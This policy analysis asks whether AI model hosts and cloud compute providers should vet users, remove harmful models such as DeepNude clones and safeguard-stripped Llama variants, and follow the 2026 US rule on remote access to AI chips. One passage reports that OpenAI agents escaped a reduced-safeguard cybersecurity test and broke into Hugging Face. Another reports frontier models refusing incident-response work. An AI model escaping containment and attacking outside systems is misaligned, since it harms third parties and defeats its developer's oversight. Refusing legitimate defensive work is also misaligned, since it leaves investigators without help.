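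The case for a duty is stronger when a host runs an image-generating app than when it only stores files, because the host's own machines generate the images. Checking each image before the user sees it would let the host block harmful ones without taking the app away from legitimate users, though it would also block some harmless images by mistake. Civitai's users have complained that its automatic filters remove acceptable models and miss seriously harmful ones.

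With **access on request**, the host or developer decides who may download the file. Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept a contract and share their contact details. Gorwa and Veale found that hosts did not check these details, and called the practice "friction theatre". Meta, however, did control access to its Llama 2 models on Hugging Face with a list of approved email addresses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest that in future only verified users with approved purposes might get the most dangerous models. These users would have to wait and give up some privacy, and a student or independent researcher might struggle to qualify. Approval also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hugging Face staff said they couldn't find a way to ensure people used GPT-4chan only for research.

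**Verifying publishers** affects far fewer people than verifying everyone who downloads. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material that Transformer found, so a host that knew who owned them could have made a ban harder to evade. Verification burdens developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who fear a lawsuit or make political satire. Checks designed for companies might also keep out talented amateurs. In August 2023, the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face included a speech recogniser that a Brazilian doctoral student had adapted from one of Facebook's.

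Some advocates want **checks before publication**. In July 2026 US Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review an image-editing Space went through before the public could use it. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers and said that filtering every prompt or scanning every output across the site was not technically possible. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether an app can produce non-consensual sexual images, so the host doesn't have to watch every request. AI Forensics says the prototype automatically flagged such apps on Hugging Face, but the update doesn't give an error rate.

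The error rate matters because hosts are so large. If Hugging Face checked all of its roughly 3 million models and wrongly held up one in a hundred, it would delay 30,000 harmless ones. Gorwa and Veale see little evidence that anyone can automate a full assessment of a model, but they think hosts could scan descriptions for warning signs and hire staff to look for harmful models. A host could therefore start with apps that edit pictures of people and leave most other uploads alone.

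Under **removal after notice**, the host waits for a complaint before deciding whether to delete the model. This costs the host little and doesn't delay new uploads, but the victim has to find the model first. It also invites mistaken or politically motivated complaints, as the youtube-dl and Xi Jinping cases suggest. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that specify what a complainant should provide, such as a test result or proof of misuse elsewhere.

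Deleting a widely used model affects many people who have done nothing wrong. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was among Hugging Face's ten most downloaded models in August 2023. Kamachee and colleagues report that the data behind the first Stable Diffusion models included child sexual abuse material, and that altered versions became effective at making sexual images of real people. The model later disappeared from Hugging Face, seemingly in response to questions from AI safety experts who described the episode in IEEE Spectrum. Abusers lost their usual source for the model, but so did artists and researchers who had built on it.

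### One evident purpose, or many

The argument for holding hosts responsible is strongest for programs like DeepNude, released in 2019. It replaced the clothes in a photograph with a naked body and worked only on pictures of women. Its creator withdrew it after a public outcry, but others reverse-engineered it and put copies on GitHub. When users reported the copies, GitHub quickly removed them under its ban on sexually obscene content. Nobody had to test the program or predict how people might use it, because undressing women was all it did. Legitimate users lost almost nothing when it was removed. Yet Gorwa and Veale found several imitations still on GitHub in autumn 2023. A legal duty to remove such programs would mostly require GitHub to enforce its own rules consistently.

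Llama 3.3 is a much harder case. It is a general language model that can write, translate and program, and Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A host that deleted it because somebody might remove the safeguards would take it away from everyone. Deleting only the altered versions looks more reasonable, since their whole purpose is to remove the refusals. But toxicologists and security testers, among others, have good reasons to ask some of the refused questions. And if someone can make a new altered version in ten minutes, deleting the old one delays an abuser by little more than that.

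The host could also delete the software that removes safeguards. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because security researchers learn from it. Even a stricter host would be acting after Meta had released the parameters. With a general model such as Llama, the most important decision is the developer's decision whether to release it at all.

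## The case for neutral suppliers, and for placing responsibility on developers or users

Opponents of supplier duties have different aims. Some think a company that rents out machines or stores files should serve every lawful customer without asking what the customer is building. Others mainly want to keep open-weight models freely available. Still others want strict rules on dangerous AI, but would apply them to the developers who make it or the people who misuse it. These aims can conflict. For example, compulsory government testing would hold developers to account but could delay or prevent the release of open models.

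### Infrastructure that asks no questions

Defenders of neutral infrastructure would treat computing and file storage like electricity. An electricity company supplies a factory without approving what the factory makes, and if the factory breaks the law, the authorities pursue its owner. A hospital, a game studio and a fraudster can all rent the same chips. US export law long took a similar approach. Cloud companies operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

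One objection to customer checks is that they create a new store of sensitive information. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would hold the home addresses and government identity numbers of a large customer's owners and key staff. Schneier on Security's *Decoupling for Security*, which concerns cloud services in general, argues that the less a company knows about its users, the less it can put them at risk. Criminals do target these companies. At least nine AI development platforms reported break-ins in October 2026, according to a count by the security company Wiz, cited by the French technology site Clubic. At Fireworks, which trains and runs open models for customers, the intruders saw billing details and, in some cases, customers' datasets and the parameters of unfinished models.

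Checks also reduce confidentiality and anonymity. A developer may not want its supplier to know the purpose of a project, especially if the supplier trains competing models. Hugging Face lets anyone download most of its models without an account, so a researcher can test a powerful company's model anonymously. A duty to identify everyone who downloads a model would end this anonymous testing.

The other main objection is that a duty to prevent dangerous uses lets private companies decide what people may build. Compute providers, like hosts, would have reason to refuse doubtful cases if the law punished them only for approving them. A refused customer might never learn the reason, and could struggle to find another provider if the largest clouds all applied similar rules. Companies further removed from AI can also influence what is allowed, as payment processors did when Civitai banned AI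 models of real people.

Advocates of supplier duties can reply that suppliers aren't neutral, since they already close accounts and delete material under their own policies. A law could replace some of these private decisions with the published conditions and appeals that Heim and colleagues propose. This reply works well for a company renting 10,000 chips, which already gives its name, but poorly for someone downloading a small model, who would lose their anonymity.

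The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud providers verify foreign customers had no such threshold for its identity checks. Rosenzweig (2024), in *know your customer as long as its not china*, supported the proposal on national security grounds. He argued that Microsoft and Amazon operate in China through partners whose systems are prone to intrusion, and that the government should compel the companies to put American interests before profits. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* likewise argues that identity checks, with reports to the federal authorities, would stop Chinese organisations from using restricted computing undetected, and adds that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such a scheme. These arguments support checking customers with links to a foreign adversary, but they do little to justify checks on a domestic researcher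 who wants privacy.

### How much a hosted model adds

Defenders of open models ask about a model's marginal risk, which is how much harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if a library book contains the same explanation, but it adds more if it also corrects mistakes that would have made a user's attempt fail.

Deleting a model can stop some abusers, but it also turns away legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 people want a model for a harmful purpose, and 900 of them would find a copy elsewhere if Hugging Face deleted it. Deletion would stop the other 100. If 50,000 people want the same model for harmless purposes, and 5,000 of them would give up when it disappeared, Hugging Face would turn away 50 legitimate users for every abuser it stopped. These numbers are invented, but the ratio depends on how many people use the model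 harmlessly, so it would be much lower for a program like DeepNude than for a general model like Llama 3.3.

The US government examined part of this question in 2024. President Biden had ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to report on the risks of publishing the parameters of powerful general models. The order gave particular attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The NTIA recommended against restricting publication at that time and advised the government to invest in the staff and systems needed to measure and respond to the risks.

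Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed this conclusion in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*. He argued that the government didn't yet know what unique harms open models might cause or which rules would be effective against them. He also listed benefits of open systems that restrictions could put at risk. Outsiders can look for security flaws in these systems and test them for discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and smaller companies can build on them to compete with larger ones.

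The NTIA's advice is weaker evidence against duties on hosts than it may seem. The agency considered whether to stop developers from publishing parameters, which would affect every user of a model. A duty to remove models made specifically for sexual abuse would affect far fewer people, and a government could impose it without restricting general models. The analogy with open-source software also has limits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can run these models but can't fully check how their developers made them.

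Open models have also improved since 2024. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts them about four months behind closed ones on average. This supports the marginal-risk argument in one way, because a host that deletes one capable model may soon see several others like it. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the developer of a closed model can cut off an abuser only if the abuser is its customer. Many leading open-weight developers are outside the US government's reach, and their models are already too widespread for anyone to switch them off.

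But a short gap also means that a dangerous capability may not stay behind a developer's safeguards for long. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release. An open-weight model with the same skill would have no such limit. The NTIA reached its conclusion nearly two years before this warning and recommended continued monitoring because such evidence might emerge.

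Advocates of host duties also reply that comparing each new model only with the latest alternative can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last, a regulator who relies on this comparison may never find a reason to act, even though the total risk has grown greatly over several years.

The other is that a copy somewhere on the internet is less useful than one that works immediately. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman says that practical access to an available model depends on the hardware and money needed to run it, how easy it is to use, and how useful it is to the person using it. Solaiman, who is Hugging Face's head of global policy, doesn't present this as a case for restricting hosts, but it helps explain why a free app on Hugging Face can add to harm even when the underlying model is available elsewhere.

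### Open models in defence

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's response became a prominent example of the value of open models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading Western models. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) reports that the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model ready on their own machines before an attack, partly so that stolen passwords and other sensitive data would not have to be sent outside the company.

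Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that attackers already use AI agents and ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same abilities. He said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His remark appears in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), a report by a Chinese state news service. Nvidia and 36 other technology companies later formed an alliance to share open models and defensive tools, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

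The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a cybersecurity test that the company ran with reduced safeguards. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. The incident weakens the case for customer checks, because OpenAI is a well-known company that would have passed them. A ban on open models would not have prevented the attack either, and could have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to respond.

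The example supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's. Closed developers could also give approved security teams a version that doesn't refuse such work, although they would have to check who those teams are. A duty to remove models built for sexual abuse would not have affected GLM-5.2, but a duty to remove any model that could help a hacker might have, because much of the knowledge needed to investigate an attack is also useful for carrying one out.

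Attacks may lead open platforms to restrict access even without a new law. In November 2026 Irene Solaiman warned on a TechCrunch podcast that repeated break-ins could force them to do so. According to Clubic, platforms might let only verified members publish models, or check developers' profiles before giving them certain features. Independent researchers and amateurs would then find it harder to take part. Solaiman said she feared open source would become less open just as it had won so much public support.

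Hugging Face has so far tried to avoid this. It has expanded its monitoring, tightened its network controls and started replacing administrators' access tokens more often, so that a stolen token soon stops working. Solaiman acknowledges that some platforms can't afford such monitoring. GitHub has tightened the conditions for publishing on npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, and shortened the life of new access tokens. Zach Steindler, a GitHub security engineer, says platforms can become safer without restricting who contributes, but his examples concern stolen accounts and harmful code. Stronger account security wouldn't stop someone from openly publishing a model for making sexual images, so advocates of duties would want the host to review the model as well.

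### Holding developers responsible

After the July attack, Delangue asked the developer, OpenAI, to publish the details so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI had no clear legal obligation to do either.

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants the law to make developers pay. Weil writes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. But the law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, or as a person with legal duties, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent.

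That would be hard even in this unusually clear case, where OpenAI had identified itself, described its decision to weaken the safeguards, and had the money to pay. OpenAI had trained the models to follow rules against such conduct and had isolated the test from the internet. Courts have no settled standard of reasonable care for testing a leading AI model, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

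Weil proposes strict liability, which already applies to activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and injures a neighbour, however strong the cage was. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category, because OpenAI's precautions failed even though they weren't obviously careless. Strict liability would also give the developer a reason to look for the cheapest ways to reduce the danger, including ones a regulator hasn't thought of.

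The threat of damages deters a developer less when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. If a test has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But if the developer could pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability would be only $10 million, so it would have too little reason to spend money on safety.

Weil's first remedy is compulsory insurance, which would let victims collect more than the developer owns. Because insurers can't cover the largest risks, he also wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller incidents, in proportion to the uninsurable harm the same conduct could have caused. In the example above, $90 million of expected harm remains uncovered without insurance. If similar tests caused a smaller, compensable incident one time in a hundred, punitive damages of $9 billion after each such incident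 would make up the difference. To set that amount, however, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts might disagree about it by a factor of a thousand.

Weil notes that bills in Rhode Island and New York would cover cases where an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. The developer would have to pay, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent. Weil does not mention the cloud compute provider.

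Mandatory testing would act before anyone suffers harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The White House has preferred a voluntary programme. According to The Straits Times' sources, it told American companies in August 2026 that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and become obsolete within 48 hours.

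Heim and colleagues also want duties on developers and object only to relying on developers alone. Liability works only if a court can reach the developer and the developer can pay. Krikorian argues against controls because many open-weight developers are abroad, but their location also makes them harder to sue or test. Someone who removes a model's safeguards on a home computer may be anonymous and have no insurance or assets.

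Supplier duties could also make developer duties easier to enforce. For instance, a compute provider could ask a developer for proof of insurance or of a completed safety test before the developer starts a large training run. This would work best for large developers that rent their computing power. It would not have prevented the July attack unless the required test or insurance conditions had covered OpenAI's internal experiments. Weil points out that most existing and proposed AI rules take effect only when a developer releases a model to others. He wants the insurance requirement to begin earlier.

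### Holding users responsible

Another answer is to punish the person who does the harm. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt, which reported the decision, added that the hard part is identifying that person.

Venzke would use existing civil rights law, new privacy law, and bans on particular uses whose harm can't be reduced enough, such as discriminatory hiring technology. He also wants suitable rules for the developers of open models. This approach leaves harmless users alone and doesn't require anyone to predict what a general model might do. Someone who makes a sexual image of a colleague is responsible for a specific act with an identifiable victim, whichever site the model came from.

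Advocates of supplier duties reply that the police must first find the user, and that suppliers' records could help. Punishment also comes too late for a victim whose images have already spread, and it may not deter someone in a country that won't investigate. The case for relying on punishing users is stronger when the harm is limited and the offender is easy to trace, and much weaker for a biological attack, where no penalty could make up for the deaths.

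### Losing foreign customers

Even people who accept customer checks worry that strict American rules will send foreign customers elsewhere. Much of this debate concerns the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled chips, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that legitimate foreign customers would still want AI if they were blocked, and would buy it from competitors. Data and feedback from these new users would help those competitors improve and keep the business after the restrictions ended. PJ Media's *The Best Way to Beat China on AI Is to Out-Innovate It* (2026) warns that a customer who builds on Chinese technology may be lost for years or decades.

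The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) accepts that companies barred from buying advanced chips can get around the ban by renting them, but argues that the House bill covers too much. The article proposes reserving the strictest controls for transactions that give a foreign buyer a lasting capability, such as a copy of a leading model's parameters, and presuming that ordinary use of a monitored service is acceptable. Allies such as Japan and Australia would get easier access if they met security standards. Egan and Heim's approach is similar, since it would also concentrate on a few risky transactions.

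These columns rely mainly on predictions, but foreign governments already worry about the reach of American law. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities seek data that American technology companies store abroad. Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* reports that a State Department cable of 23 November 2026 blamed misconceptions about the act for governments' decisions to exclude American companies from sensitive projects. Requiring American cloud providers to report on foreign customers could add to that distrust, even if the requirement covered very few of them.

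Supporters of controls reply that the lack of a rule also has drawbacks. *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a Barron's report that the Chinese company Tencent had secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tencent could not lawfully buy the chips, but it could rent them. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from IAPS, argues that the Senate version of the act defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

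The Tencent case also shows that a customer who leaves an American cloud may still depend on American chips. BIS used this dependence in its November 2026 rule, which, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), covers foreign data centres that use controlled hardware. A customer therefore couldn't avoid the rule just by moving from an American cloud to a Japanese one, but might avoid it by moving to Chinese chips. The competition argument is strongest against duties that only American companies have to meet, and it will become stronger if Chinese chips become a good substitute for Nvidia's.

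### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy people should give up to prevent a rare disaster. Much of it, however, depends on factual questions:

- **What can a supplier detect without reading a customer's code, data or requests?** The privacy cost of a duty depends heavily on this, as does the number of harmless customers it would affect.
- **How many refused users find the same service elsewhere, and how much time and skill does that take?** A delay of ten minutes provides much less protection than one of six months.
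- **How much does a particular open model help an attacker beyond existing tools, and how much does it help defenders?** The answer may differ between sexual images, cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- **Do identity checks stop determined offenders in other industries, and what do they cost?** Such checks may mainly catch careless people, or they may produce records that help investigators later.
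- **How many legitimate foreign customers would leave because of the checks, and could they find comparable chips?** Customers who threaten to leave may stay if the alternatives are slower or more expensive.
- **How often can courts identify the responsible developer or user and make them pay?** If they usually can, suppliers have less need to act as gatekeepers.

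## What governments now require of compute providers

The US government has tried since 2021 to make compute providers verify the identities of some customers, but most of its attempts never took effect. The main exception is a rule on remote access to AI chips that BIS, the US export-control agency, put into force on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. It doesn't require anyone to find out whether a customer is building something dangerous, and no American rule makes a provider vet an ordinary domestic customer.

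### Early federal attempts

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, which made their attacks look domestic, and moving on before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing, storage and networking, to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The department could also restrict accounts from particular countries or people. The order did not concern AI specifically, and providers had no new duty until the department finished the rules.

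President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold for AI developers of 10²⁶ FLOP of training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required any company that owned or acquired a computing cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second to report the cluster's location and computing power. That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at top speed. This requirement applied to compute providers but did not cover their customers. The order separately directed the Commerce Department to propose that IaaS providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending these duties.

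By then the Commerce Department had published a proposal, dated 29 January 2024, that combined the two orders. It would have applied to American IaaS providers and, through them, to foreign resellers of their services. Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, recording details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. The provider would have had to certify this programme to the department every year. The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, even a foreign student's single small server. Providers would also have needed a way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so they would have had to ask every customer for some information. A company that ran an approved programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

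Under a second part of the proposal, a provider that learned a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. This requirement came closer to a duty concerning dangerous AI because it depended on what the model might be able to do.

Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so providers have no duties under the proposal. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to require training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order, which covers the identity checks, so the department could still finish that part of the rule without a new order.

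### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered domestic customers too. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster above the same threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which initially meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million.

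The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have kept the records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models. These duties resemble the record-keeping and enforcement roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers.

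Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be equally dangerous. SB 53, which California passed a year later, places duties on developers of the most advanced models but omits the vetoed bill's section on cluster operators.

### Conditions on chip sales to China

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China some chips that it had previously presumed it would refuse, including Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches conditions to these sales. One limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Another, set out in the Federal Register, requires the company that finally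 receives the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

The American seller applies for the licence, but the recipient of the chips, which may be a Chinese cloud company, must do the checks. One example the condition gives of an unauthorised party is a user prohibited under BIS's existing end-use and end-user rules. The recipient must therefore screen remote users against those rules, but the condition doesn't require it to look for dangerous models.

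The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, three days before BIS published the H200 rule. The bill would give BIS a new power to write rules, but cloud companies would not have to check anyone until BIS used it. The bill had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had argued for the bill but issued its own rule without it.

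### The November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this includes the company's foreign subsidiaries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But a Chinese company could apparently still rent the same chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as data centres there sold computing to customers in China.

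The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American technology with both civilian and military uses. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to restricted companies. A large amount is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the chips' combined total processing performance.

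A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

The rule covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It binds chip makers, server makers, resellers, and domestic and foreign data centre operators. BIS will judge each licence application on its merits, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals outright. The usual exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence don't apply.

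The rule is an "interim final rule", which means it took effect on publication, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule in response.

### How much computing 12 million TPP is

TPP is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length prevents a chip from appearing more powerful just because its maker quotes its speed on very short ones. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

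**989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP per H100**

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips**

National Law Review also calculates 758 chips, or about 95 standard eight-chip servers, using a slightly different figure for each chip. It takes fewer of Nvidia's newer chips to reach the limit, either 334 B200s or four racks of 72 B300s each. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that never came into operation, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new rule formally repeals that scheme.

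If the 758 H100s run at 40% of their top speed all year, they perform:

**758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

That is close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The same chips would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP in Biden's order. BIS's limit therefore covers projects much smaller than those Egan and Heim wanted providers to report.

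These thresholds are only partly comparable, because Biden's order and the EU's law count the computation used to train a model, whereas BIS counts the hardware a customer can use. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below BIS's threshold, yet could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One that rented 800 for a week would exceed the threshold, but could perform about 2 × 10²³. Hardware is easier to check in advance, since a data centre operator knows how many chips it has promised a customer. Measuring total computation, as in the compute accounting that Heim and colleagues describe, would give a better indication of what the customer could have trained.

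It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined, which matters to operators with many small Chinese customers. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding them together. Two Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would then exceed the limit. Katten describes the limit as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, in which case neither would exceed it.

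Splitting the chips among buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold, which applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads as a single system. The links can be digital, so the sites need no dedicated cable. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. The threshold doesn't obviously cover a customer who rents 500 H100s from each of three unconnected companies, unless the customer joins the machines into one system.

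### Customers, owners and customers' customers

A server maker that wants to ship 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Osaka must ask who will rent them. If the data centre plans to rent 900 of them to a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai, the shipment needs a licence, even though neither the chips nor the direct customer will be in China.

The Singaporean company might instead be independent but train models for a Chinese one. The rule also covers this case, because it applies to computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as explaining that "for" includes renting to a customer who trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. So the rule might still cover a company with no Chinese owners if it rents chips to run a model for a Chinese client. The server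 maker therefore has to learn about its customer's customer, and sometimes about that customer's clients.

The server maker doesn't have to conduct all these checks itself, but BIS expects it to obtain enough information about the data centre's own KYC checks to show that they are adequate. Those checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. BIS says this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

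Ownership is harder to judge than headquarters. A French company with a Chinese investor holding 20% of its shares has no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the data centre's checks should still identify the investor. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be treating control, as well as ownership, as grounds for considering someone the ultimate parent. Jones Day goes further, describing companies owned or controlled from the restricted countries as covered. A licence may therefore be required in more cases than the word "headquartered" suggests.

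The Osaka data centre might be unable to answer, or might refuse, perhaps because its contracts promise confidentiality. BIS would treat either response as a "red flag" and presume that the server maker knows about a prohibited use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before shipping. "Knowledge" in export law already includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

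This presumption helps BIS reach foreign data centres without inspecting them. A data centre that wants new chips has to pass its supplier's checks, and the supplier has reason to insist on them because it risks breaking the law. The presumption also spreads customers' private information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, so details about a data centre's tenants may end up with several hardware companies.

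### Data centres that already have the chips

A data centre can change tenants after its chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the machines never move. The operator must then get a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. Anyone who supplies covered hardware without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance.

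Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Tencent, for example, reportedly rents 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection. If the chips are B200s, they total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. Both companies would need to find out quickly whether BIS will allow the arrangement to continue.

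BIS also claims that an older control, in section 744.23, already covered some rentals. It requires a licence for hardware exported "for" a restricted company, which BIS now interprets to include hardware for a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing. The older control has no 12 million TPP threshold, so a Chinese company renting 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s would exceed the 50% limit while staying far below the new one. BIS says the control has worked this way since 2023 and that companies in violation should report themselves.

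**Commercial recommender systems** are the main exception to the new section. These are tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses which videos a social media user sees next. The definition excludes systems that generate new content, so a Chinese shopping site could use chips under the exception to recommend shoes but not to run a chatbot that answers questions about them. BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the data centre may not supply the chips for anything else under the exception.

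This is one of the few parts of the rule that depend on the customer's purpose, and it may be one of the hardest to verify because the same chips can run either kind of system.

The rule separately requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there may divert them. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft, for example, could receive chips for a Malaysian data centre under this exemption, but would still need a licence to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only approved companies.

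### Whether BIS has the authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its rule on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order uses it in place of "artificial intelligence".

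BIS previously concluded that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing power over a network, in a 2009 opinion that it reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider doesn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggested that it needed Congress to give it the power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations, supports every part of the rule.

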